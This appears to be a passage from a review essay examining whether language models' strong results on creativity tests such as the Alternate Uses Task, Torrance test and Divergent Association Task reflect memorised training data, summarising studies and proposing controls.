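Human answers to these questions are easy to find online. Stevenson and colleagues posted their data, including English translations, on the Open Science Framework, a public research archive. Haase and Hanel posted theirs there too, as did Hubert and colleagues. Researchers have shared other sets more privately. For example, *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) used 3,047 answers from 109 people, which the original researchers supplied with permission for research use.

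GPT-4 can't have learned the answers of Haase and Hanel's 100 participants before it took their test, because the participants gave those answers only about a month before its release. The 14 models in the 2025 study came later, and that study reused all five objects from 2023. Some of these models could have learned the earlier participants' answers to the same questions, although the research archive file containing those answers may never have been in their training text.

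Trained scorers may also give high scores to recalled answers. CLAUS was trained on 136,621 rated answers, about five times as many as Ocsai. If a language model's training text included some of the same answers, the model might repeat uses that the scorer had been trained to rate highly. Researchers do reuse rated answers, as when Moon and colleagues took their human answers and ratings for the brick and the knife from a study published in 2023.

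There is good evidence that trained automatic scorers favour models, though the reason seems to be the detail in the models' answers. In *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) rescored 4,813 Italian answers about uses for a shoe and a fork from their earlier comparison of ChatGPT-4o with 81 students. Human judges had ranked the model between the less original and more original halves of the students, but Ocsai, CLAUS and ChatGPT-4o itself all ranked it first. The researchers then cut every answer down to its core idea and had the three systems score them again.

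| Scorer and version of the answers | ChatGPT-4o | Less original students | More original students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocsai, full answers | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.70 |
| Ocsai, core ideas | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.80 |
| CLAUS, full answers | 3.31 | 2.96 | 3.09 |
| CLAUS, core ideas | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| ChatGPT-4o, full answers | 3.49 | 2.37 | 3.07 |
| ChatGPT-4o, core ideas | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.78 |

After the extra detail was removed, the more original students scored highest on all three, though Ocsai's difference was too small to be sure of. ChatGPT-4o's ratings of its own answers fell by 1.43 points. Domanti and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Vikram Arora and others, that did not find this reversal. In that study, Ocsai still scored the chatbots' answers higher after similar trimming.

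Neither study shows whether the scorers give higher scores to phrasing that resembles their training answers. Trimming changes an answer's length, but a short answer can resemble those training answers as closely as a long one. To test for this effect, researchers could express the same idea once in words close to the scorer's training answers and once in words far from them. Ocsai is less reliable for models' answers than for people's. Its scores correlated with the judges' at .59 for the students' answers alone, but at only .28 once the model's answers were included. Ocsai alone scored both GPT-4's answers in 2023 and those of all 14 models in 2025.

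### The reply that only the product counts

Several of the researchers argue that the source of an answer doesn't affect whether it is creative. Koivisto and Grassini point out that the standard definition "does not specify the internal processes that produce the creative idea". Haase and Hanel argue that a machine doesn't need emotions or experiences to count as creative, since the definition mentions neither. Haase and colleagues use the term "functional or output-based creativity".

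This is a reasonable answer to critics who think only a conscious being can be creative, but it doesn't answer Burnell, whose objection also concerns the product. If GPT-4 took an idea from a web page, the idea isn't new, and it fails the definition no matter what went on inside the model. The AUT's scorers can't detect such copying because they see only the answer. Most of these studies also tested only half of the definition. Neither Haase and Hanel nor Hubert and colleagues measured usefulness, and Koivisto and Grassini told their judges to put novelty first.

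Stevenson and colleagues reject the reply altogether. They agree with Margaret Boden and the psychologist Dean Simonton that process matters. For example, they would not call a brute-force search creative, whatever it found.

Whether a model recalled its ideas matters little to someone who wants uses for an old tyre, but much more to someone with a newly invented object, because nobody has yet written down uses for the model to recall. Although Koivisto and Grassini emphasize the creative product, they call for "completely new tests for which no prior ideas exist".

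## GPT-4 on a test whose questions are not published

The Torrance test's publisher, STS, keeps the questions confidential, so GPT-4 is less likely to have seen them in training. In *The originality of machines*, Guzik, Byrge and Gilde (2023) gave the verbal form to GPT-4 eight times, each in a new ChatGPT session, and to 24 undergraduates aged 20 to 31. Research assistants copied out GPT-4's answers by hand, and STS's scorers marked all 32 sets without knowing which were GPT-4's. STS based its norms for this level on 2,718 students beyond high school.

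All eight GPT-4 sessions scored in the top 1% for fluency (the number of relevant answers) and originality (the number of uncommon answers). The students averaged the 61st percentile for fluency and the 59th for originality. For flexibility (the number of different categories of answer), GPT-4 averaged the 97th percentile and the students the 57th.

The students had to work within the test's time limits, while GPT-4 was limited only by the test's cap on the number of answers. The originality score on the verbal form is a count of original answers, so a longer list has more chances to earn points. But length can't explain GPT-4's whole lead. In "Just Suppose", the activity about an improbable situation, 95% of GPT-4's answers counted as original, compared with 24% of the students'.

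GPT-4 did less well on flexibility in three activities: guessing causes, guessing consequences and improving a product. In each, it gave significantly more answers than the students but did not cover significantly more categories. The study was small and could have missed a real difference, but the result is what we would expect if GPT-4 often gave several versions of one idea.

Guzik and colleagues chose the Torrance test partly because it is confidential. They argue that ChatGPT has no access to the questions, so it "will have to generate the responses, not simply retrieve them from its database". They also opted out of sharing their sessions with OpenAI, to protect the test.

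Even if GPT-4 had never seen the questions, it could have memorised the same answers from somewhere else, such as a craft blog.

### What has leaked out

Some of the questions have been public for years. *Relating Inter-Individual Differences in Verbal Creative Thinking to Cerebral Structures*, a brain-imaging paper from 2013, describes two of them with sample answers. One asks for ways to improve a toy elephant, such as turning it into a money box or a pillow. The other asks for uses for cardboard boxes, such as a feeder or a bathtub for animals. A review by Alabbasi and colleagues lists the objects in the unusual uses activity as cardboard in Form A and tin cans in Form B. The review came out less than five months before GPT-4, perhaps too late to be in the model's training text.

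An undated trade magazine article, *The games people played*, describes the elephant and the boxes too, along with a question about what would happen if clouds had strings hanging down to Earth. *The effect of the creative problem-solving approach on creative thinking skills* includes pupils' answers to the "Just Suppose" questions in both forms, such as "walking among clouds". That paper dates from 2026, so GPT-4 can't have learned from it, but later models might.

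Calling the questions "never published" is too strong, although Guzik and colleagues don't name the form they used and nobody has shown that any of these pages was in GPT-4's training text.

The test also uses familiar objects by design. Torrance adapted the unusual uses activity from Guilford's brick test and chose tin cans because children could get them more easily than bricks. A model can therefore recall uses for these objects without having seen the test booklet.

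The question formats are also public. STS advertises exercises in asking questions, improving products and "just supposing". Hubert and colleagues describe a verbal Torrance task about the consequences of imaginary events and give an example in which people no longer need sleep. A model can learn answers that fit such questions without seeing the questions themselves, because some consequences suit almost any strange event. "Insurers would rewrite their policies" (an invented example) works for clouds with strings, children who turn into giants and a world without sleep. Such an answer fills in a template, but few students are likely to give it.

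An answer like that could easily earn a point for originality, because it probably isn't on the scorers' list of common answers. The 95% figure for "Just Suppose" therefore shows that GPT-4's answers were unlike most people's, but they may still have been common in its training text. GPT-4 could also have earned the point eight times by giving the same unusual answer in all eight sessions.

Replacing the human scorers with GPT-4 doesn't solve this problem, because GPT-4 has no list of what was in another model's training text or its own. *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models* (2024) adapts the Torrance test for models and uses GPT-4 to score the answers, which makes large experiments much cheaper.

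### A contest with a new problem

The same three researchers, Byrge, Guzik and Gilde, later acknowledged that AI results on well-known tests such as the AUT may simply reflect training data that included the questions. For *Artificial Intelligence and the creative process* (2025), they therefore entered GPT-4o in the 2023 World Solutions Challenge, a problem-solving contest for schools run by Future Problem Solving Program International (FPSPI), a non-profit that Torrance founded.

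That year's theme was how AI would change work, play and learning. The researchers gave GPT-4o the same instructions as the human teams, including a six-step method: list the challenges, choose an underlying problem, propose solutions, set criteria, rank the solutions and write an action plan. They submitted three unedited entries from separate sessions. Trained evaluators, who didn't know that any entries came from AI, scored them alongside 68 entries by teams from grades 7 to 9.

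| Measure (maximum score) | School teams, average | GPT-4o, average | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness (10) | 4.80 | 8.78 | < .001 |
| Impact (10) | 4.90 | 8.67 | .005 |
| Humaneness (10) | 5.13 | 8.67 | < .001 |
| Creative strength (10) | 4.98 | 7.56 | .064 |
| Action plan (20) | 9.61 | 17.11 | .003 |
| Total (60) | 29.42 | 50.78 | < .001 |

One GPT-4o entry had the highest average total in the contest, and another had the third highest. GPT-4o's lead was statistically significant on every measure except creative strength. Byrge and colleagues say GPT-4o matched the students on creative strength, and suggest this could reflect the limits of models that work by matching patterns.

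Three entries are too few to support that conclusion. GPT-4o's lead on creative strength was large, at 2.58 points out of 10, or about one standard deviation. Whether it is significant at the usual threshold of .05 also depends on the method. A second test, which shuffles the labels "student" and "AI" to see how often chance produces such a gap, gave p = .075. A third, a mixed-effects model, gave p = .011. GPT-4o probably did better on creative strength too, but by an uncertain amount.

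It is also unclear whether the problem was new to GPT-4o. In July 2023, FPSPI (2023) announced that the contest would start in late September and that winners would be named in late October. Byrge and colleagues cite the organiser's website for the theme and six guiding questions, so at least these were public at some point, but the full problem may not have been. According to Future Problem Solving's *Challenges* page, students in 2026 get the materials through the organiser's online platform, though access may have worked differently in 2023.

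OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about seven months after the contest was due to end, so either the evaluators scored the entries much later than planned or the entries came from an earlier model. If they came from GPT-4o, its training text could have included pages that went online during the contest.

GPT-4o could have recalled a lot of relevant text even if the problem had been completely secret, because by 2023 people had written widely about AI regulation, bias and misinformation. It could have assembled a strong plan from existing policy proposals that most 13-year-olds had never read. The high scores for effectiveness and impact fit this explanation well, since proposals that experts have worked out tend to be practical.

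### Asking a model to recite the test

Researchers can check whether a model has memorized a test by asking it to recite the questions. Han, Song and colleagues (2025) did this in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* with four questionnaires about personality, values, morality and "dark" traits such as narcissism. None of the four measures creativity, but the method would work for creativity tests too.

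The researchers gave 21 models five tasks. In the first, they gave a model only the name of a questionnaire and the number of an item, and asked it to write out the item. They compared the embeddings of its attempt and the real item, so a good paraphrase also scored well. For comparison, they measured how similar the real items were to a general description of the trait or value they measure. The other tasks tested whether models could fill in a missing keyword, say what an item measures, apply the scoring rules and choose answers that would produce a given score.

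| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item (similarity) | .31 | .56 | .32 for a general description |
| Fill in the keyword (share correct) | .39 | .79 | no clear baseline |
| Say what an item measures (accuracy score, F1) | .94 | 1.00 | .20 for guessing among five traits |
| Apply the scoring rules (average error) | .44 | .01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
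| Hit a target score (average error) | .45 | .10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

Han and colleagues conclude that popular questionnaires are strongly contaminated, and GPT-5's results on the first two tasks support this. GPT-5 did best on the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire, where it supplied 84% of the missing keywords. But the average model's attempts to write out items were no closer to the real ones than a general description would have been.

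The near-perfect results on the third task are weak evidence of memorisation. Anyone who knows what extraversion is can tell, without having seen the questionnaire, that "I see myself as someone who is reserved" measures it. They could largely guess the scoring rules too, because "strongly agree" usually earns the most points unless the item is worded in the opposite direction.

Guzik and colleagues could easily have run a similar check on the Torrance test by asking GPT-4 to name the objects in Form A and Form B, or to list the common answers that earn no points for originality. A model that had memorized this list could avoid those answers and raise its score without producing any new ideas.

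If GPT-4 had failed the check, the result would have been less informative, because a model may have learned from a text even if it can't reproduce the text on request.

### Writing new questions after the training cutoff

A stronger control is to give people and models both published questions and closely matched new ones written after the models' training cutoff. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) did this in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, using questions about whether someone had broken a rule. In one published story, a restaurant bans dogs to keep out unruly pets. A blind man who comes in with his guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, while another customer who brings a naughty monkey does the opposite.

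For the new version, the researchers changed the names, the phrasing and some details, such as replacing the monkey with a squawking parrot. They also rewrote the stories for three other rules, including a ban on shoes indoors. Each of 115 people saw either the old or the new stories and rated how much they agreed that the rule had been broken. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, did the same in 240 runs each. The researchers finished collecting answers in January 2025, and the latest training cutoff among the models was May 2024.

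Both wording and purpose affected the ratings of people and of all four models, in the old stories and the new ones. The estimated effect of wording on people's ratings fell from 3.08 in the old stories to 2.78 in the new ones, which the researchers hadn't expected. It also fell for every model, from a range of 3.08 to 4.2 in the old stories to a range of 2.62 to 3.54 in the new ones. The models had no published ratings of the new stories to copy, yet their judgements shifted in the same direction as people's.

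Nunes and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models hadn't just memorised people's answers to particular stories. Their design does less to rule out that the models were reusing a learned pattern. If the rule is about noisy pets, a story about a parrot is much like one about a monkey, so a model that had learned the old story could apply much of it to the new one. Reusing a pattern this way may be all we want from someone applying a rule, but on a creativity test it would amount to filling in a template.

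Questions that are new to one model may also not be new to later ones. When Nunes and colleagues repeated the experiment with more recent models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, their new stories were already online, so they say they could no longer be sure that the models hadn't seen them.

### Objects nobody has written about

For the AUT, the object has to be new, or at least so rare that hardly anyone has written about other uses for it. A search found no AUT studies that gave language models rare, recent or invented objects.

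Recent studies still use familiar objects. Haase and colleagues chose theirs partly for "general familiarity". *CreativityNeuro* (2026), which tries to make models more creative by adjusting their weights, uses a brick, a paperclip and a fork. Moon and colleagues added a fork to their brick and knife to study people working with GPT-4. The human answers in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* include 604 uses for a shoe, 532 of them unique, from 109 people. If 109 people can produce that many, the internet probably contains thousands.

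Using familiar objects lets researchers compare their results with earlier ones and use scorers such as Ocsai, which were trained on answers about the same kinds of object. With an invented object, researchers would need new human answers and ratings.

They would also need to allow for the possibility that invented objects are simply harder. The matched design offers a way to do this. Suppose that $M$ is the models' average originality score and $P$ is people's, as rated by judges who don't know the source. The researchers could then calculate:

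$$D = (M_{\text{familiar}} - M_{\text{invented}}) - (P_{\text{familiar}} - P_{\text{invented}})$$

If $D$ is well above zero, models' scores fall more than people's when the object is new, which suggests that recall was raising the models' scores on familiar objects. If $D$ is close to zero, models relied on stored uses either little or about as much as people, who also remember many of their answers.

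Template filling could still keep $D$ low. If the object were a fist-sized sponge that becomes as hard as stone below 5°C, a model could suggest using it as a doorstop or turning it into a planter, as it might for a brick or a boot. The sponge could also be kept in a fridge, where it would go soft if the fridge became too warm. That use depends on the property the researchers made up, so judges would need to rate whether each answer uses such a property, as well as how original it seems.

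## Naming ten unrelated words

The DAT asks for ten unrelated nouns, so a model can't answer it by recalling uses for a brick, as it could on the AUT. But the DAT always asks the same question, whereas the AUT's question changes with the object, so a model that has learned one good list of nouns can give that list every time. The question has been public since 2021, and people can take the test on its official website.

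### How the score works

The standard method scores only the first seven valid words, so a misspelling or two doesn't spoil a list. Seven words form $7 \times 6 / 2 = 21$ pairs. A program looks up each word in GloVe, a collection of embeddings built from counts of which words occur near each other in a huge body of text. It calculates the semantic distance for every pair, averages the 21 distances and multiplies by 100:

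$$\text{DAT} = \frac{100}{21}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(v_i,v_j)\bigr)$$

Here $v_i$ is the embedding of word $i$. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores could in theory run from 0 to 200 but typically fall between 50 and 100.

A three-word example with invented similarities shows the arithmetic. If the cosine similarity is 0.80 for "cat" and "dog", 0.05 for "cat" and "treaty", and 0.10 for "dog" and "treaty", the distances are 0.20, 0.95 and 0.90. They average 0.683, so the list scores 68.3. Replacing "dog" with "gravel", which has a similarity of 0.15 to "cat" and 0.05 to "treaty", changes the distances to 0.85, 0.95 and 0.95 and raises the score to 91.7.

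One close pair lowers the score less in a list of seven words than in a shorter list. If a single distance fell from 0.90 to 0.20, the seven-word score would drop by about 3.3 points. That is still about half a standard deviation among the people Hubert and colleagues tested, who averaged 76.95 and took about two minutes each.

### Models against people

In *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, Chen and Ding (2023) compared five models with 8,572 people. They first ran each model at the equivalent of a temperature of zero. GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314) scored 89.1, higher than 96.1% of people. GPT-3.5-turbo (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) scored 80.8, above the human average, and three smaller open models scored lower. But GPT-4's 96.1% is based on essentially one list of words, because a model hardly varies its answer at that setting.

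The researchers then tried temperatures from 0.1 to 1. Scores rose for every model except GPT-4, though invalid answers also became more common.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues used a much larger human sample, 100,000 people from five English-speaking countries, and collected 500 answers from each model. GPT-4 scored higher than people on average, Google's GeminiPro about the same, and the newer GPT-4-turbo lower than GPT-4. Unlike Chen and Ding, they found that GPT-4's score rose with temperature. At 1.5, the highest setting, it averaged 85.6, which was higher than the scores of 72% of people. The two results may differ because Chen and Ding did not test temperatures above 1.

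Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also tested models released up to June 2025, and none reached the average score of the top half of people. They see this as a persistent gap between machines and the most creative people. However, the comparison favors the people, because the researchers chose the top half by their scores on this same test. That selects people who happened to do well that day, while a model's average includes its bad answers. If human scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is higher than the scores of about 79% of people, so a model could outscore three-quarters of people and still be below that average.

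Shen and Uzzi's *Human versus Machine Creativity* (2026), the study with the most model answers, covers about 10,000 people and 200,000 answers. People and models both averaged about 79, but people's scores ranged from around 35 to 95 and models' only from 70 to 85 (HKU Bulletin, *Beating the Bot*, 2026). An earlier version of the study, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, found that models scored lower when they had to answer as Leonardo da Vinci, Marie Curie or Steve Jobs.

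Haipeng Shen told the magazine that the equal averages made sense because models learn from human text and so should match people on average. This can't be the whole explanation, since models that all learned from human text score very differently. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, October 2026) reported results for 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 700 answers from each. Larger models tended to score higher, but the gains shrank with size. After adjusting for size, the researchers estimated that Mistral's models scored more than 12 points above the Qwen models, about twice the standard deviation of people's scores.

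Scores from different studies are hard to compare directly because the scoring and instructions differ. Zhuo and colleagues scored all ten words, which makes 45 pairs, and their 26,585 participants averaged 80.86. The standard instructions forbid specialised vocabulary, such as technical terms, but Chen and Ding left this rule out of their prompt. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a collection of creativity tests for models, copied their prompt and advises researchers to examine it before using the results.

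### Rare words score well

The missing rule matters because the scoring favours rare words. GloVe learns a word's embedding from the words that appear near it, so a rare word has an unreliable embedding, which often lies far from the others. A list of obscure nouns can therefore score well even if some of them are related.

Chen and Ding measured a word's rarity by its surprisal, $-\log p(w)$, where $p(w)$ is how often word $w$ occurs in ordinary text. Lists with higher average surprisal scored higher, whether people wrote them or the nouns were drawn at random. When they adjusted for surprisal, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo still beat the average person, but GPT-4 lost much of its lead.

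Rarity might also explain why both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored higher in a study by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues when told to use "a strategy that relies on varying etymology". Words with unusual origins are often uncommon, so the instruction may simply have drawn out rarer words.

Nakajima and colleagues replaced GloVe with SBERT, an embedding model that breaks rare words into more familiar pieces. This reduced but did not eliminate the scores' dependence on word frequency. The two methods ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of .73.

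### The same words again and again

In the main comparison by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists. GPT-4 used "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%. The most common word among people was "car", which 1.4% of them used. Shen and Uzzi found a similar contrast. A random sample of 1,000 words from people's answers contained 577 distinct words, compared with 181 in a sample of the same size from models' answers.

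This repetition has no effect on a DAT score, which depends only on the distances between the words in one list. Rarity scoring would lower the score of a repeated answer, but a list that scores 89 on the DAT will score 89 in each of 500 runs. The model then appears both highly creative and consistent, with error bars close to zero, although the researchers have learned about only one list.

A single attempt can't show whether a person is recalling a memorised list, because someone who had learned ten far-apart words from a news article about the test could give the same answer as someone who had just thought of them. Researchers can detect repetition in a model by running it hundreds of times in new chats, but a person would remember their earlier attempts. The 1.4% for "car" comes from 100,000 people answering once each, so it doesn't measure how often one person would repeat the same words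 if they forgot each attempt.

Repetition doesn't prove recall either, since a model may arrive at "microscope" afresh each time. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also point out that as the temperature rose, GPT-4 repeated itself less and scored higher. They conclude that its high scores don't come simply from repeating a well-chosen set of words. The temperature result is good evidence against a single stored list, and so is the fact that GPT-4-turbo repeated itself most but scored lower than GPT-4. The temperature result is weaker evidence of creativity, because a higher temperature makes word choice more random, and randomly chosen words score very well.

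The models may be filling in a template. Chen and Ding print one example list from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5-turbo, and many of the words pair off by category:

| Kind of word | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Large animal | giraffe | elephant |
| Musical instrument | tambourine | guitar |
| Field of study | philosophy | mathematics |
| Feature of nature | volcano | ocean |
| Household appliance | refrigerator | television |

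The human example includes "birdcage", "obituary", "pasta" and "flagellate", which don't fit as neatly into categories. Three lists are too few to establish a pattern, and people could also use the sensible strategy of taking one word from each of ten categories. But a model that does this doesn't need a memorised list or a new idea about how the words relate.

Researchers could test whether a model is recalling a stored list or filling in a template by asking for a second list that uses none of the words in the first, then a third, and so on. A model relying on a stored list would soon run out of words, and its scores would fall. A model using a template could continue for much longer, because it would have many animals and instruments to choose from. People could take this version too, since it works even if they remember their earlier answers.

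### Words drawn at random

Nouns drawn at random from WordNet, a large database of English words, outscored most people and most models in Chen and Ding's study. Nakajima and colleagues centred their study on the same comparison. They tested 15 models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and collected 500 answers from each at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, though some models couldn't run or gave unusable answers at the highest temperature. They also used a program to draw 500 lists of ten nouns from WordNet with no regard to meaning.

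Under SBERT scoring, no model family averaged higher than the random lists at any temperature. Higher temperatures raised scores for some families and lowered them for others. The researchers conclude that the DAT is not a valid test of creativity in language models, because a procedure with no creative ability scores at least as high.

But the random lists had an advantage. The prompt told the models to avoid technical terms, while the program could draw any single common noun in WordNet, however obscure. In a later check with GloVe, the researchers had to drop 12 random lists because GloVe contained fewer than seven of the ten words. SBERT reduces the bonus for rare words but doesn't remove it. Drawing only from nouns that most people know would be fairer and might narrow the gap.

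Despite this result, the DAT can still be useful for people, who find it hard to choose words at random. Chen and Ding explain that a person's memory tends to supply related words, so a high score shows that the person overcame this tendency. They argue that models have a similar tendency. When they asked models just to write ten nouns, the words were more closely related than under the DAT instructions. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found the same for every model they tested with the prompt "make a list of 10 words".

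Models therefore change their answers to suit the request rather than listing whatever nouns come first. But a model that had memorized a list of unrelated words along with the DAT question would also pass this check, because the plain request for ten words would not prompt it to recall that list.

The DAT is also a poor place to look for new combinations, because the words in a list don't have to be linked, only far apart in meaning. Randomly chosen words can meet that requirement as well as words drawn from memory or imagination can. An AUT answer, by contrast, links an object to a use, and that link may be new.

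### Does naming the test help because models know it?

Chen and Ding chose the DAT partly because AUT answers may already be in a model's training text. But that text could also include the DAT question, articles about the test and lists that scored well. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't check whether models had seen the prompt, and call this an uncontrollable confound. Because models may have seen the test, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of research on creativity and AI, recommends treating GPT-4's lead over people in Hubert and colleagues' study as an upper limit.

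Nakajima and colleagues looked for signs of such familiarity by asking the same models for ten words that "maximize the Divergent Association Task (DAT) score", without explaining the task. Each model answered 500 times at a temperature of 1.0. Most model families scored higher on average than with the standard prompt, and most of the differences were statistically significant. The researchers conclude that familiarity with the test affects DAT scores.

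A model that knew nothing about the DAT would have had to guess the goal from the words "divergent" and "association", and could easily have produced ten words associated with each other. The higher scores therefore suggest that most of the models had learned from their training text what the DAT rewards. This isn't surprising, since the test had been public for years when companies released most of these models.

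Whether that knowledge caused the improvement is much less clear, because the two prompts differed in several ways:

| Part of the prompt | Standard prompt | Test-naming prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Says the words should differ in meaning | Yes | No |
| Names the test | No | Yes |
| Asks for the highest possible score | No | Yes |
| Allows only nouns | Yes | No |
| Rules out technical terms | Yes | No |

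The models may have scored higher because they were free to use more technical words, which tend to be rarer. Nakajima and colleagues' filter removed words that weren't nouns before scoring, but their description doesn't suggest that it removed technical nouns. The models may also have responded to the clear target, as someone told to get the highest score might try harder than someone told to list different words, even if both understood the task equally well.

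A model can also know the purpose of a test without knowing a good answer. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues wrote in a 2024 preprint that models, like people, have no direct access to the algorithm that computes the scores. The sentence does not appear in the 2026 version. A model may well have read the formula, but it would still need to choose words that are far apart in GloVe or SBERT, whose numbers it can't look up without tools. It could choose them using what it has learned about which words are related, or it could repeat lists that high scorers had posted online.

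Three more prompts would help separate these explanations. The first would keep the standard rules and add the name of the test. The second would keep the rules and ask for the greatest difference in meaning, without the name. The third would give the test an invented name, such as "the Lexical Spread Task". If only the real name raised scores, knowledge of the DAT would be the best explanation. If the second prompt raised scores as much as the first, the models would have benefited from a clearer instruction.

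### Ten different words about one thing

Nakajima and colleagues designed the Conditional Divergent Association Task (CDAT) so that a list of random words would fail. The model receives a cue word and must list ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible but still related to the cue. Gemini 2.0 Flash's list for "unity" included "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and "inclusion". The researchers used 539 cues, all common nouns from the 10,000 most frequent words in a standard collection of English texts. Each model gave one list per cue at each temperature.

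The first seven valid words get two scores. Novelty is the ordinary DAT score. Appropriateness is how close the words are to the cue $c$ on average:

$$\text{App} = \frac{100}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\bigl(1+\cos(v_c,v_i)\bigr)$$

Here $v_c$ is the cue's embedding. To be ranked, a model must produce words that are, over all the cues, significantly more appropriate than nouns drawn at random. The researchers then rank the models that pass by average novelty, rather than adding or multiplying the two scores.

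Every model passed at every temperature. Smaller, faster models generally ranked higher than larger ones, whose words stayed closer to the cue but were less varied. Nakajima and colleagues use this pattern as the basis for their hypothesis about the effects of alignment. As the temperature rose, novelty stayed fairly flat for several large models, such as Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but increased more for some small ones. The researchers note that this fits the hypothesis but can't confirm it, since the models differ in many other ways.

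The ranking depends heavily on how low the minimum standard is. By the researchers' estimate, about eleven lists would distinguish even the weakest model from random nouns, so passing shows only that the cue had some influence on a model's words. Once a model passes, more relevance doesn't improve its rank, but choosing words less related to the cue can. The small models with the highest novelty also had the lowest appropriateness. Someone who valued both qualities equally would have less reason to call these models more creative. When the researchers plotted the two scores against each other, no model family came first on both.

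The human sample is too small to settle which balance is better. Eleven volunteers, none a native English speaker, produced 99 usable lists for 70 of the cues. The small models came closer to these people's novelty scores, but the researchers treat the comparison as exploratory. The model rankings were similar under GloVe, SBERT and fastText embeddings, with correlations from .87 to .96, but quite different under BERT embeddings.

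A single stored list is nearly useless on the CDAT because the test has 539 cues. "Ocean", "microscope" and "elephant" may be far apart in meaning, but they have little to do with the cue "unity", so a model would need a separate list for each cue. Probably no one has published such lists, especially for a test this new. The CDAT is therefore much better protected than the DAT against contamination in the narrow sense.

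A model can still build each list from stored associations. The training text must contain many sentences in which "unity" appears near "harmony" or "coalition", and thesauruses list its opposites. To do well, a model could recall one word from politics, another from music and a third from mathematics, each of which writers have often linked to the cue. That particular set might be new even though the training text already contained each link. Common cues make this easier because writers have used them in many settings.

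The scoring even rewards associations that people already make. Embeddings also come from text, so a word counts as close to the cue largely when people already use the two in similar contexts. Suppose a model answered the cue "unity" with "gravel" because loose stones bind into a road only under pressure. A reader might find that original and apt, but the program would probably mark "gravel" as irrelevant.

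## Finding the word that links three others

Unlike the DAT, the Remote Associates Test (RAT) has an answer key. For "print", "berry" and "bird", the answer is "blue", which links the three as "blueprint", "blueberry" and "bluebird". Researchers often take items from a set of 144 that the psychologists Edward Bowden and Mark Jung-Beeman published with the solutions in 2003. A model could get a perfect score on that set by memorising the solutions.

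### Copied answers and wrong answers

In 2022, Stevenson and colleagues found that GPT-3 appeared to have copied its answers to the Remote Associates Test (RAT) and to insight problems. They took this as a sign that its training data probably included many creativity tests. The evidence is stronger for the insight problems because their answers are at least a sentence long. A correct RAT answer is a single word, so it matches the manual whether the model copied it or worked it out.

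A year later, two newer models did badly on the RAT. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (Speed, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 four times and GPT-4 twice on 22 items. GPT-3.5 got between 9% and 45% right, and GPT-4 got 50% and 59%.

Speed gave no credit for a correct word with a wrong explanation. For "river", "note" and "account", one reply correctly gave "bank" but explained the link to "note" with "notebook" instead of "banknote". GPT-3.5 made ten such mistakes in one session, so ordinary scoring could have raised its result by up to 45 percentage points. A model that remembered the answer without working it out might well make these mistakes, but so might one that got to "bank" from "river" and "account" without checking "note".

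Speed doubts that contamination was a major problem because many of the tests were hard to find, GPT-3.5's scores varied between sessions, and whether a model reported having seen an insight problem before was unrelated to whether it solved it. The last reason is weak, because models have no reliable record of what they were trained on. The varying scores suggest that GPT-3.5 hadn't memorised the answer key well, though a partly memorised answer could also appear in one session and not the next.

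Newer models solve nearly all the items. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* gives scores for dozens of models on 30 of the published items. GPT-4.1 solved 29, GPT-5.4 solved 28 and GPT-3.5-turbo solved 24, while a one-billion-parameter Llama model solved none. Models with higher RAT scores also ranked higher on three measures of creative writing (correlations of .44 to .62). But when the researchers adjusted for general ability using MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the correlations fell to between .08 and .28, and none was statistically significant. They conclude that the RAT mostly measures general ability. That fits either explanation, since a more capable model is usually better at searching for a word and also remembers more of its training text.

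A model won't necessarily recall answers that are online. In *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023) used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which players sort 16 words into four linked groups. A fan site lists the solutions, but GPT-4 never solved more than seven of the 494 puzzles in the test set, while the show's contestants solved 285. The researchers take the low scores as a sign that the puzzles weren't in the training data, but GPT-4 could equally have seen the solutions and not retained them.

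The puzzles include words chosen to look as if they belong to the wrong group. When the researchers randomly swapped whole groups between puzzles, which removed many of these traps, GPT-4 solved up to 68. If it had memorised the original puzzles, breaking them up should have lowered its score.

### Remembering the answer or the parts

A model can use memory on the RAT in two very different ways. It can remember the solved item, with "blue" as the answer to "print, berry, bird", or it can remember words such as "blueberry" and search for the answer itself. Everyone who solves the item needs the second kind of memory. If $A(c)$ is the set of words that form a compound or common phrase with the cue $c$, the solver is looking for a word in all three sets:

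$$A(\text{print}) \cap A(\text{berry}) \cap A(\text{bird})$$

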